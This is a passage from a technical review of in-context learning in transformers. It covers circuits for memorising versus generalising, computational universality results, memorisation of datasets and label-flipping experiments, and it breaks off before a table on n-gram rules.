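Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. To generalise from transitions, the networks used a statistical induction head, like the models of Edelman and colleagues. To memorise from transitions, they used a circuit with three stages: an encoder, a pool and a decoder. Let $s_i$ be the state at position $i$. The circuit computes

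$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The first attention layer pairs each state with the one before it, and the first MLP layer encodes each pair as a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence to form a task vector $\varphi_n$. The second MLP layer, $\psi$, combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the probabilities $\hat\pi_n$ for the next state.

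The encoding of pairs must be nonlinear. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB are both half A and half B. If $\lambda$ were one vector for the first state plus another for the second, its average over a long sequence would be the same for both patterns. An encoder with a separate component for the pair AA can distinguish them, because AA never occurs in the first sequence.

To confirm what the task vector does, the researchers took it from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities. The researchers found that the vector represented how likely each stored chain was, rather than the transition frequencies in the sequence. The vector plays much the same role as a function vector in a language model, but in this network the researchers could trace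 the circuit that produces it.

### Why there are two thresholds

The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, results from competition between two circuits during training. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's output as a mixture of the two circuits' predictions. Training gives more weight to the circuit that currently predicts better, and that circuit then receives more of the gradient. An early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer as the number grows. With 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Some of the 64 networks formed the induction circuit early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps.

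The researchers tested this explanation by changing how quickly each competing mechanism was learned. Slowing learning in the induction circuit without changing the architecture roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the second MLP layer the identity of the current chain raised the threshold about tenfold.

Their theory also explains why the induction circuit forms reliably. In these sequences, weak correlations between nearby states push both attention layers toward the circuit from the start of training. For a sequence of length $N$, the formation time should grow roughly as $N/\log N$, so doubling the length from 256 to 512 would multiply it by about 1.8. In the toy task of Muşat and colleagues, which lacks such correlations, the same doubling increased it fourfold. The $N/\log N$ scaling held for simple training methods, but not for more sophisticated optimisers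 and position encodings.

Capacity sets the upper threshold. Below it, memorising eventually reaches a lower training loss than generalising, so a network that has learned to generalise will slowly switch to memorising. Gibson and colleagues consider this a form of overfitting. The time before the switch grew roughly as $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, where $K_2^*$ is the threshold, so halving the distance to the threshold makes generalisation last about four times as long. They estimated $K_2^*$ at about 7,000 from this curve and about 5,000 from the share of chains that the networks memorised. Both figures are extrapolations, because no finite run can show that a network would never switch.

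To find out what limits capacity, the researchers built a smaller network with only the encoder, pool and decoder. Adding an encoder layer barely changed the number of chains the network could memorise, while removing a decoder layer reduced it about tenfold. So the network can recognise more chains than it can map to the right probabilities.

The recognition circuit can also generalise, however. With ten states there are 100 possible pairs, so a task vector with about 100 dimensions can hold the frequency of every pair in the sequence. If such a network trains on enough different chains, its decoder learns to compute the transition probabilities from these frequencies, and the network generalises without an induction head. If it trains on few chains, it memorises them, even though the vector is large enough to hold the frequencies. Gibson and colleagues found similar behaviour in a full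 transformer when they forced its second attention layer to attend evenly to all positions. A task vector in a language model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has retrieved a stored task.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that generalisation on such tasks is an early stage of memorising. They study kernel regression, which compares a new prompt with all the training prompts using a fixed measure of similarity. It has no attention heads and can't form circuits. As its training data grow, it learns the simple polynomial parts of the target function before the complicated ones.

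The worked example shows how this could produce generalisation. For stored slopes of +1 and −1 and a noise variance of 1, the memorising predictor simplifies to

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \tanh(S), \qquad S = \sum_i x_i y_i$$

Here $S$ is 2.5, and $\tanh(2.5)$ is 0.99, as before. The tanh function is nearly a straight line for small $S$ and flattens out at ±1 for large $S$, which is what pulls the estimate towards a stored slope. A learner that has found only the straight-line part would estimate the slope as a multiple of $S$. For prompts with two examples and normally distributed inputs of variance 1, the best multiple is $S/5$, which gives 0.5. (That this is exactly the true slope is a coincidence.)

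The best multiple depends only on the mean and variance of the slopes, so it is the same for slopes drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 as for slopes of +1 and −1. The prediction $S x_{\text{query}}/5$ also has the form of one gradient step from zero. It is a polynomial of degree three because each term multiplies an example's input, its output and the query.

Turnbull and Simon show that this holds approximately in higher dimensions. A kernel learner first predicts from the average training task. It then learns the degree-three part, which nearly coincides with the generalising predictor if the tasks vary equally in all directions. It learns the higher-degree parts later, and these depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull its estimates towards particular tasks. In this account, a generalising model has underfitted the memorising predictor, and it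 generalises less well as it fits that predictor better.

The experiments with kernels reached only 50,000 training prompts, too few to reach the last stage, so the researchers also trained networks with fixed random features. These networks were most accurate on new tasks after roughly a million prompts and began to memorise after about ten million. The researchers also trained a network on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. This network generalised almost perfectly and still had not memorised the tasks after a billion prompts. The slopes +1 and −1 form such a set in one dimension.

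They then tested whether transformers, which can change their internal features, also use the finer statistics to memorise. They trained each 12-layer model on a set of 256 tasks with eight-dimensional inputs. The sets had the same mean and covariance but different fourth-order statistics, which measure how far the tasks depart from a normal distribution. All the models first approached ridge regression. The model trained on ordinary random tasks then began to memorise. A model trained on tasks whose fourth-order statistics were 30 per cent of their usual size began later, and one trained on tasks with these statistics set to zero kept generalising until training ended.

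Raventós and colleagues' base model needed at least 16,384 tasks with the same number of dimensions before extra training favoured generalising. The number of tasks may therefore matter mainly because large random samples resemble the distribution they come from. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalising depends on how close the training tasks are to a normal distribution.

Their use of "underfitting" is compatible with the earlier evidence that the threshold did not result only from short training. Raventós and colleagues agree that their generalising models had not reached the lowest possible training loss, but it is unclear whether more training would get them there. Turnbull and Simon expect kernel learners to memorise eventually, given unlimited data, while Gibson and colleagues estimate that a transformer of limited capacity never will if there are too many tasks.

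The theory also leaves some behaviour unexplained. With $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the degree-three part recovers on average only a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the true weights, or 64 per cent for 16 examples in eight dimensions. The best single layer of linear attention recovers the same fraction, but transformers can come much closer to ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon derive their results only for linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and do not claim to have proved the idea for in-context learning in general. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues moved the lower threshold by slowing one circuit without changing the training tasks, so task statistics can't be the only cause there.

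According to Turnbull and Simon, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains the temporary generalisation as a weighted combination of the memorising and generalising predictors. In the worked example, equal weights would give a prediction of 0.70, and shifting the weights would move it towards 0.99 or 0.42. Turnbull and Simon stress that their own account, by contrast, derives the change from theory without fitting curves to training runs.

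### Training tasks and test tasks that differ

In most of these experiments, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated the error when the two distributions differ. They studied linear regression with one layer of linear attention and let the tasks' weight vectors vary more in some directions than in others. Part of the error depends on how well the directions of variation in the training tasks match those in the new tasks.

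A simple version of their measure conveys the idea. If $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the covariance matrices of the training and test tasks, the mismatch is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\bigr)$$

Suppose the training tasks have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 in two directions. The mismatch is 1 if the test tasks have the same variances and 1.67 if they are swapped. It falls to 0.67 if the test tasks vary only in the first direction, with a variance of 2. A model can therefore do better on tasks that vary only in the direction where the training tasks varied most than on the training distribution itself. The full measure also accounts for the limited number of training tasks, the noise and the length of the prompt.

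More diverse training tasks reduced the error when the training and test tasks matched well, but adding training tasks could increase it when they matched poorly. One likely reason is that the model learns more precisely from a larger sample which directions the training tasks hardly vary in, and then gives less weight to evidence in those directions. With few training tasks, training on a distribution more concentrated than the test distribution could even reduce the error, although too much concentration increased it.

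The full measure also ranked the errors of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLP layers almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). But Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention can't represent the memorising predictor. Letey and colleagues' theory therefore covers how a generalising model depends on the spread of its training tasks, but not when a model begins to retrieve individual tasks.

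## What a fixed transformer can compute from its prompt

In the experiments on regression and Markov chains, a new task differed from the training tasks only in its numbers. A general-purpose computer, by contrast, runs any program it receives as input. Calling a transformer general-purpose could mean that some set of weights lets the prompt act as a program, that training finds such weights, or that language models pretrained on text already behave this way. Researchers have proved that suitable weights exist, but those proofs don't establish what training finds or what existing models do.

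### Weights that run a program from the prompt

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it works like a simple computer. Its input contains a list of commands, a memory, and a scratchpad for intermediate results. On each pass, the network executes one command, and its whole output becomes the next input.

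The computer needs only one type of command, SUBLEQ (short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"). SUBLEQ(A, B, C) subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to command C; otherwise, it continues with the next command. Suppose addresses 1, 2 and 3 hold the numbers 3, 4 and 0. Command 1, SUBLEQ(1, 3, 2), puts 0 − 3 = −3 at address 3 and jumps to command 2. Command 2, SUBLEQ(3, 2, 3), then puts 4 − (−3) = 7, the sum of 3 and 4, at address 2.

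To execute a command, the network uses position vectors as addresses to copy the numbers it needs from memory to the scratchpad, then copies the result back. Nine layers with two heads each are enough for SUBLEQ. With 13 layers and a more flexible command, the looped transformer can also invert matrices or train a small neural network on data in the prompt. A longer program needs more passes through the loop but no more layers.

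A language model doesn't have this kind of loop, since it adds one token at a time instead of rewriting its whole input. The looped transformer's memory is also limited to the space in its input, and the network's width must grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Giannou and colleagues speculate that models such as GPT-3 might use similar subroutines, but they urge caution because nobody trains language models in a way that resembles this construction. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a 23-layer network without attention can also work as a programmable computer when it runs in a loop.

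Language models run in a loop, because every token they write becomes part of their input. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves by construction that a single transformer of finite size can use this loop to compute any computable function, for inputs of any length, if it receives the right prompt.

The prompt lists instructions for a machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The machine can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell holds, or halt. Leaving aside how the construction encodes its input, this program adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s:

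1. Move one cell to the right.
2. If this cell holds 1, go back to instruction 1.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.

If the tape starts with 110 and the machine is at the first cell, the transformer writes a record of the steps: move right, jump back, move right, don't jump, write 1, halt. It has no tape, so it has to work out the tape's contents from this record. For instance, before the second decision about jumping, the record contains two moves to the right, so the machine must be at the third cell. The input is also given as a record of imaginary steps that write it on the tape.

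Attention heads retrieve the needed information from the record. One core operation finds the earliest point at which a running total, such as right moves minus left moves, had its current value. This resembles the matching in an induction head, except that it compares computed quantities rather than tokens.

A finite transformer can't have memorised every computable function, since there are infinitely many. The weights contain only the rules for executing instructions, while the prompt contains the program. But the proof makes several assumptions that language models don't meet:

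- **Attention.** Each head gives all its attention to the best match, or divides it equally between ties. A softmax always leaves some attention for other positions.
- **Precision.** The main theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues then show that the number of bits need only grow with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. This can still be demanding, because the guaranteed gap between competing attention scores shrinks with the fifth power of the sequence length. At 1,000 tokens it is about $10^{-15}$, ignoring constant factors, which takes about 50 bits to represent. Many language models run on 16.
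- **Output length.** A computation that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, takes up to about $t \log t$ written tokens. The proof sets no limit on $t$, whereas a language model has a limited context.
- **Weights.** The researchers built the transformer by hand, so the theorem doesn't imply that training would find such weights.

### A universal machine in Gemini's prompt

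Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, claim that an existing language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They gave it a system prompt containing 2,027 rules for the simulation, each specifying what to output after a particular pair of symbols.

A loop outside the model stores a string of symbols that represents the machine's tape. At each step, it sends the model the rules and two neighbouring symbols from the string. The model looks up the pair and outputs one or two symbols, which the loop adds to the end of the string. The loop then moves forward one symbol and repeats.

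The string therefore works as a queue. Most of the time, the model only copies the first symbol of the pair to the back. At the Turing machine's reading position, other rules change the symbol or move the position to a neighbour. Moving left is easy because each rule depends on a symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so a symbol can react to a mark on its right. Moving right requires extra marks that travel around the string many times. For a string of $n$ symbols, one step to the left takes $2n$ calls to the model and one to the right takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$. With 100 symbols, that is 200 and 980,400 calls.

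Every call contains the same rules and one pair of symbols, so only 2,027 different calls are possible. Gemini answered all of them correctly in a test with randomness switched off. If it always gives the same answer to the same call, errors can't build up over a long computation.

Schuurmans and colleagues regard their loop as a natural extension of ordinary text generation, which also appends each output to the sequence. But a language model normally writes directly after the text it has read, while their loop adds the output to the end of a string that the model mostly can't access. The loop also tracks the current position and provides memory that can grow without limit. Only 16 of the rules make the string longer, and without them the system could run only computations that fit in the initial space.

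The model then only has to look up pairs in a table. The same paper proves that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine in the same kind of loop, so universality in this sense doesn't distinguish large language models from a table of short symbol sequences. It also conjectures that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal, in which case universality would be no evidence of what training adds.

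The experiment is better evidence that a pretrained model can reliably look things up in its prompt, since Gemini applied 2,027 arbitrary rules without a mistake. Heads that match several tokens at once could in principle do this, because each rule in the prompt is a pair of symbols followed by the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini uses such heads.

### Training a general learner

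*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) investigates what training can produce. By "general-purpose" they mean that a learning algorithm works on many different datasets, which is a much weaker property than being able to run any program.

They generated large numbers of tasks from a single dataset, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each task $k$, they multiplied every image $x$ (as a list of pixel values) by a random matrix $A^{(k)}$ and shuffled the labels $y$ with a random permutation $\rho^{(k)}$:

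$$(x, y) \;\rightarrow\; \bigl(A^{(k)}x,\; \rho^{(k)}(y)\bigr)$$

The transformed images look like noise, and a handwritten 3 may have the label 7 in one task and 1 in another. Similar images still tend to have similar transformed versions, however, so a model can learn the task from labelled examples. The transformer read a sequence of such examples and predicted the label of each new image. As the number of training tasks grew, its behaviour passed through three phases:

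| Phase | Tasks from training | New tasks from the same dataset | Tasks from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising tasks | Accurate at once, no gain from examples | No gain from examples | No gain from examples |
| Identifying tasks | Improves with examples | No gain from examples | No gain from examples |
| General learning | Improves with examples | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

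General learning required at least 8,192 tasks, a sufficiently large model, and a whole sequence of examples as input. A network given only one image at a time could fit more tasks with more weights, but it never generalised to new ones.

The researchers then tested a transformer trained only on transformed MNIST digits. It received 99 labelled examples from each of several datasets and had to classify the hundredth item. They compared it with an LSTM trained in the same way and with a network that learned each dataset by gradient descent, updating its weights after every example:

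| Test dataset | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

Each dataset has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10 per cent. The results for clothing and Japanese characters are strong evidence that the transformer had learned a procedure for learning, since it had trained only on digits. On clothing it did as well as a transformer trained on transformed clothing images. On photographs and house numbers it was barely better than chance. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45 per cent when the researchers first passed the images through a network pretrained on photographs, so harder data required prior knowledge as well as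 a general procedure.

Kirsch and colleagues also found that performance depended less on the number of weights than on how much information a network could carry from the examples to its prediction. An LSTM has to compress its whole input into a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer keeps keys and values for every position in every layer, so its memory grows with the prompt.

Training could be difficult even with suitable data. In one case, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps, then suddenly dropped. The plateau disappeared when the researchers used the same label permutation for part of each batch, which gave the model an easier task to memorise first. The trained model accepts only inputs of a fixed size and a fixed number of labels, and it can't process the millions of examples that ordinary learning algorithms often use. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context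 Generalization* (2025) continues this research by training a transformer on several smaller, domain-specific datasets.

A general learner may also need different algorithms for different data. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single transformer can contain several algorithms and choose between them based on the prompt. One way to choose is to check a simple property of the examples first. For instance, if every output is 0 or 1, the transformer can use classification instead of regression.

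The other way is to try several algorithms on some of the examples and test them on the rest. Suppose the prompt contains (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the candidates are ridge regression with penalties of 0 and 5. On the first two pairs, these give slopes of 2 and 1, so they predict 6 and 3 for the third. The correct value is 6, so the transformer would use the penalty of 0.

To see whether training produces similar behaviour, Bai and colleagues trained a standard transformer on linear regression with two levels of noise, 0.1 and 0.5. The higher level has 25 times the noise variance, so its best ridge penalty is also 25 times as large. With 20 examples, the model came close to the lowest possible error at both levels, while ridge regression with any single penalty did worse. This doesn't prove that the model selects an algorithm in either of the ways they constructed, because averaging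 the predictions for the two noise levels, weighted by how well each level fits the examples, would do at least as well. Their constructions also replace the softmax with a simpler function, and the transformer can select only among algorithms that its weights already contain.

### How many links a single pass can follow

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes. Each layer can use the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps the model can compute in one pass.

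Suppose a prompt contains links from a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e. An induction head can follow one link, such as a to b. Getting from a to e would seem to require four lookups in four separate layers.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that long chains need far fewer layers than this. In their task, the model performs an induction head's lookup $k$ times, each time starting from the position it has just found. Each lookup goes further back in the sequence, so the links have to appear in reverse order. Without the words "leads to", the example becomes "d e c d b c a b a". All positions do their lookups at the same time:

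| Starting position | One link (after layer 2) | Two links (after layer 3) | Four links (after layer 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final a | b | c | e |
| b in "a b" | c | d | none |
| c in "b c" | d | e | none |
| d in "c d" | e | none | none |

The first two layers form an ordinary induction circuit. In the third layer, the final "a" attends to the "b" it has found and reads "c" there, because "b" has already found its own next link. In the fourth, it attends to that "c", which has already found "e" two links further on. Each layer doubles the distance, so the number of layers needed is

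$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

One head per layer is enough, and the vectors don't have to grow with the length of the sequence. By this formula, a 32-layer transformer could follow about a billion links, far more than a prompt would contain. So limited depth alone can't explain why a large model fails on a short chain.

The paper also shows that the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of $k$ unless the heads or their vectors become much larger. This lower bound applies to chains that grow with the prompt, and it relies on a widely used but unproven conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that machines that exchange messages in rounds need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to distinguish one ring of $N$ points from two rings half that size.

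Training can find the doubling solution, at least on a small scale. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Models with four layers performed well on up to 4 links, those with five layers on up to 8, and those with six on up to 16, as the formula predicts. The models' attention patterns also closely matched the doubling solution's intermediate lookups. When the paper appeared in February 2024, no theory explained how training arrives at such solutions, and the researchers listed this as an open question.

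Chains are a favourable case because the lookups can run in parallel. According to earlier work that Sanford and colleagues cite, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited width cannot do tasks such as matching parentheses or evaluating nested logical formulas once the input is long enough. A particular model may still solve every case up to some length.

### Written steps and repeated lookup

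Writing intermediate steps relaxes this limit, because each new token starts another pass through all the layers. In the chain example, the model can write "a leads to b", then "b leads to c", and so on. Each line requires only one lookup. To write "c", a head finds the earlier "b leads to" and copies what follows. It must match "b" as well as "leads to", because "leads to" appears in every link. The order of the links in the prompt no longer matters, because all of them come before the written steps.

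Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least $k$ tokens to follow $k$ links, if the prompt is long enough compared with $k$ and the size of the layer. A deeper model can follow several links in each pass, so it can write many fewer tokens. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 32,000 layers of computation in sequence. But a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token, so the model has to write down whatever it needs for the next stage. Errors also compound over many written steps.

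Written steps therefore make an induction head more powerful without changing its operation of matching and copying. A universal machine must also update its memory, compute new values and decide which instruction comes next. In the SUBLEQ example, the answer 7 doesn't appear in the input, so copying can't produce it. Lookup was enough in the Gemini experiment only because the prompt listed the result for every possible pair, while the outer loop stored the string and moved along it. Induction heads are general-purpose in that they apply one operation to many kinds of content. That operation could be part of a universal computer, but finding induction heads in a language model doesn't show that the model has the other parts or that training has connected them.

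## Tests of pretrained models on unfamiliar content

Researchers can also test a pretrained language model without tracing its circuits. They give it prompts in which its stored knowledge and the examples lead to different answers, or in which its stored knowledge should not help. The simplest case is runs of random tokens, which induction heads can copy. Results on whole tasks, such as classifying film reviews or estimating prices, are harder to interpret because the model may already know the task.

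### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. A model could use the examples to learn which reviews get which label. It could also just recognise that the task is to judge sentiment, which it can already do.

Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance dropped only slightly. According to *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2025), Min and colleagues tested 12 language models on various classification tasks and concluded that the set of possible labels, the kind of input and the format are what matter. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) cites three later papers in which the random-label result did not hold for every task and model. Wei and colleagues (2023)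 flipped the labels or used meaningless ones, and found that larger models followed the new labels.

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from labels. In a balanced task with two labels, about half of the random labels are right by chance, and the rest follow no rule that the model could adopt instead, so even a model that can learn from labels may do best to rely on what it already knows. Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that the model could adopt. If a model that classifies 90 per cent of reviews correctly ignores the flipped labels in its examples, its answers will match the flipped labels only 10 per cent of the time. If it learns from them, its answers could match up to 90 per cent of the time.

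But a model that follows flipped labels has only learned to swap two words, and it still relies on its training to tell praise from criticism. Similarly, a prompt with the labels 0 and 1 renames a distinction the model has already learned. These experiments can show that a model doesn't always give its stored answer, but it could still be retrieving a stored procedure for judging sentiment and renaming the outputs.

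### Task recognition and task learning

Pan and colleagues (2023) reconciled the conflicting results by dividing in-context learning into two abilities. Task recognition is identifying the possible labels from the examples without using how the texts and labels are paired, and task learning is learning that pairing. Random labels leave recognition intact but give the model no consistent pairing to learn. Labels such as 0 and 1 don't indicate the task, so the model has to learn from the pairing. A model that is good at recognition but poor at learning would behave as Min and colleagues found, and one that is good at both would behave as Wei and colleagues found. Nafar and colleagues point out that Pan and colleagues used simple classification tasks and older models, such as GPT-3 Ada.

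Yang, Cho and Inoue traced task recognition and task learning to different attention heads in newer models (*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, September 2025). (They are not the group that described symbolic induction heads.) They studied six models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt.

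They scored each head by its output $a$ at the last position. Let $u_y$ be the unembedding vector for label $y$, let $y^*$ be the correct label, and let $\hat a$ be the part of $a$ that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. The two scores are

$$S_{\text{rec}} = \|\hat a\|, \qquad S_{\text{learn}} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y\neq y^*}\; a\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_y)}{\|\hat a\|}$$

For example, suppose two labels have perpendicular unit vectors. A head that adds 3 to the scores of both labels has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0, because it raises both equally. A head that adds 1 to the correct label's score and leaves the other unchanged gets 1 on both measures.

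In Llama 3 8B, ablating the top 3 per cent of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were among the prompt's labels from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent, so accuracy also fell sharply. Ablating the top 3 per cent of learning heads reduced that share by only about 10 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, because the model usually still gave one of the prompt's labels but often chose the wrong one.

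Ablating induction heads had about the same effect as ablating recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped far more than expected by chance. The prompt format helps explain this. If every example ends with "Sentiment:" and a label, the last token before the answer is always a colon. An induction head then attends to the tokens that followed the earlier colons, which are a mixture of all the labels. Its output can indicate which words are possible answers, but not which one fits the new review.

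Yang and colleagues also added the outputs of recognition heads from prompts with examples to prompts without any. This raised accuracy to about the level that examples give. On these datasets, examples mostly help by showing which labels to use, and the model can already classify the text. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, the outputs of learning heads helped more than those of recognition heads.

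"Task learning" may be a misleading name for the second group of heads, because they attend mainly to the new text rather than to the examples. With ordinary labels, a head that promotes "positive" after an enthusiastic review may be using only stored knowledge about sentiment. Prompts with arbitrary labels give better evidence of task learning. Ablating the same heads still reduced accuracy there, so the heads must depend in some way on how the prompt pairs texts with labels. Ablating the recognition heads did little harm on these prompts, which suggests that recognition heads respond to particular label words. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that they were more consistent than learning heads across datasets with different labels.

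### Regression with and without names

Numbers allow a finer comparison than labels. Nafar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to estimate used car prices, medical insurance costs and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes. A prompt contained 10, 30 or 100 examples with up to three features each. The researchers varied how much of the task the model could recognise:

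| Prompt | Names of features | Outputs in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Real, such as "Mileage" | True |
| Anonymous | "Feature 1", "Output" | True |
| Randomised | Real | Random numbers |
| Direct question | Real | No examples, but the mean and spread of the output |

The models predicted worst when the outputs in the examples were randomised, and adding more of these examples made the predictions even worse. The models were therefore using the outputs, even though the real names identified what they were estimating. Nafar and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed this effect because stored knowledge dominated in the tasks Min and colleagues used. The models also predicted better from anonymous prompts than from direct questions, so they could learn from numbers alone.

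Real names helped most with 10 examples, when the models generally did better than ridge regression and random forests, standard methods that have no stored knowledge of cars or insurance. With 100 examples, names gave little advantage, and all methods performed about equally well. On the admissions data, which Nafar and colleagues consider the least likely to have appeared in training, names made almost no difference. They conclude that in-context learning lies on a spectrum between learning and retrieval, and that more examples move a model towards learning.

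The experiment shows that the models use the outputs in the prompt. But it doesn't show that they fit a function to them, because averaging the outputs of similar examples would also fail when those outputs are random. The models also picked up patterns unrelated to the task. When the researchers sorted the examples by output, predictions rose if the order was ascending and fell if it was descending.

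Language models may still recognize a dataset when the names are hidden. Adding anonymous features helped the language models more than it helped the standard methods, and the gains were not proportional to how informative the features were. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the numbers in training. They did not find this effect in the admissions data.

### Memorised datasets

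Earlier research supports this suspicion. Golchin and colleagues split items from public datasets into two parts, gave GPT-4 the first part and the item's label, and asked for the second. Without examples, GPT-4 reproduced 11 to 16.5 per cent of the items exactly or almost exactly, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 complete items from the same dataset in the prompt, it reproduced 18 to 63.5 per cent, and with 100 or 200 items, 24 to 75 per cent. The prompts did not name the dataset, and leaving out the labels usually made little difference. Examples can therefore cue a model to reproduce stored text, as expected under stored-content retrieval.

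On three of the four datasets, GPT-4's classification accuracy rose with the share of items it could reproduce, with correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. On the fourth, the correlation was −0.30. Each correlation is based on only five prompt sizes, and accuracy and the share of reproducible items could both increase with the number of examples for separate reasons. GPT-4 was also more accurate on the items it could reproduce, but these may have been easier.

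Some of the completions may not require memory. The share of correct completions was highest for WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence often settles what a pronoun in the first refers to. After "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", GPT-4 correctly wrote "Pete is very successful". A model that has read 200 such pairs can guess the form of the answer and then has only two likely names to choose from. TREC, a dataset of questions, provides more convincing evidence of memorization. GPT-4 completed "How many cubic feet of space does a" with "gallon of water occupy?" and could reproduce about 40 per cent of TREC items.

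*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) measured how much memorised data inflates few-shot accuracy. It found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised parts of many popular tabular datasets, and that GPT-4 could generate two of them in full. Five open models had usually memorised only the first few rows. The researchers then gave both GPT models 20 examples from a table and asked for the label of another row, using five memorised datasets and five new ones that showed no sign of memorisation. They presented each dataset in four formats that left the classification problem essentially the same. The averages below are for GPT-4 and exclude the fifth new dataset, a synthetic one about a fictional spaceship, where removing the names did not cause the drop seen elsewhere.

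| Format | Titanic passengers (memorised) | Average of five memorised datasets | Average of four new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 89% | 69% |
| Small changes to digits, names and identifiers | 82% | 85% | 70% |
| Reworded columns, rounded numbers | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| No meaningful names, rescaled numbers | 65% | 74% | 55% |

When the data was reworded, GPT-4's performance fell by about six percentage points on memorised data but did not fall on new data, which suggests that it had recognised particular rows. Removing the names and natural scales lowered performance on both kinds of data. This second drop suggests that GPT-4 was using general knowledge, for instance about how income relates to education, rather than memory of the table.

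The effect of stored content is even clearer with share prices. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the values of the NASDAQ index on 20 days and asked for the next one. Its error was 0.07 per cent for 2020, before its training data ended, and 1.30 per cent for 2022. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20 per cent in 2022.

These experiments show that high few-shot accuracy on a public dataset is poor evidence of in-context learning. They can't show how much of the accuracy on new data comes from such learning. The researchers could not inspect what the GPT models had trained on. The memorised and new datasets differ in other ways, although it is hard to see why those differences would make only the memorised ones sensitive to rewording.

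### Rules built from training text

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how far simple statistics of the training text can describe a model's predictions. He trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, so he could count every short sequence in its training data.

His rules use up to seven of the latest tokens. Each rule keeps a token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. If $\alpha$ is the resulting pattern, the rule gives the next token $t$ the probability

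$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\text{count}(\alpha\,t)}{\text{count}(\alpha\,*)}$$

where * stands for any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks for "the * dog". If that pattern occurs 100 times in the stories with some token after it, and "slept" follows it 12 times, the rule gives "slept" a probability of 0.12.

For every prediction the model made on 100 new stories, Nguyen searched for the rule that came closest to the model's probabilities and checked whether the two agreed on the most likely token:

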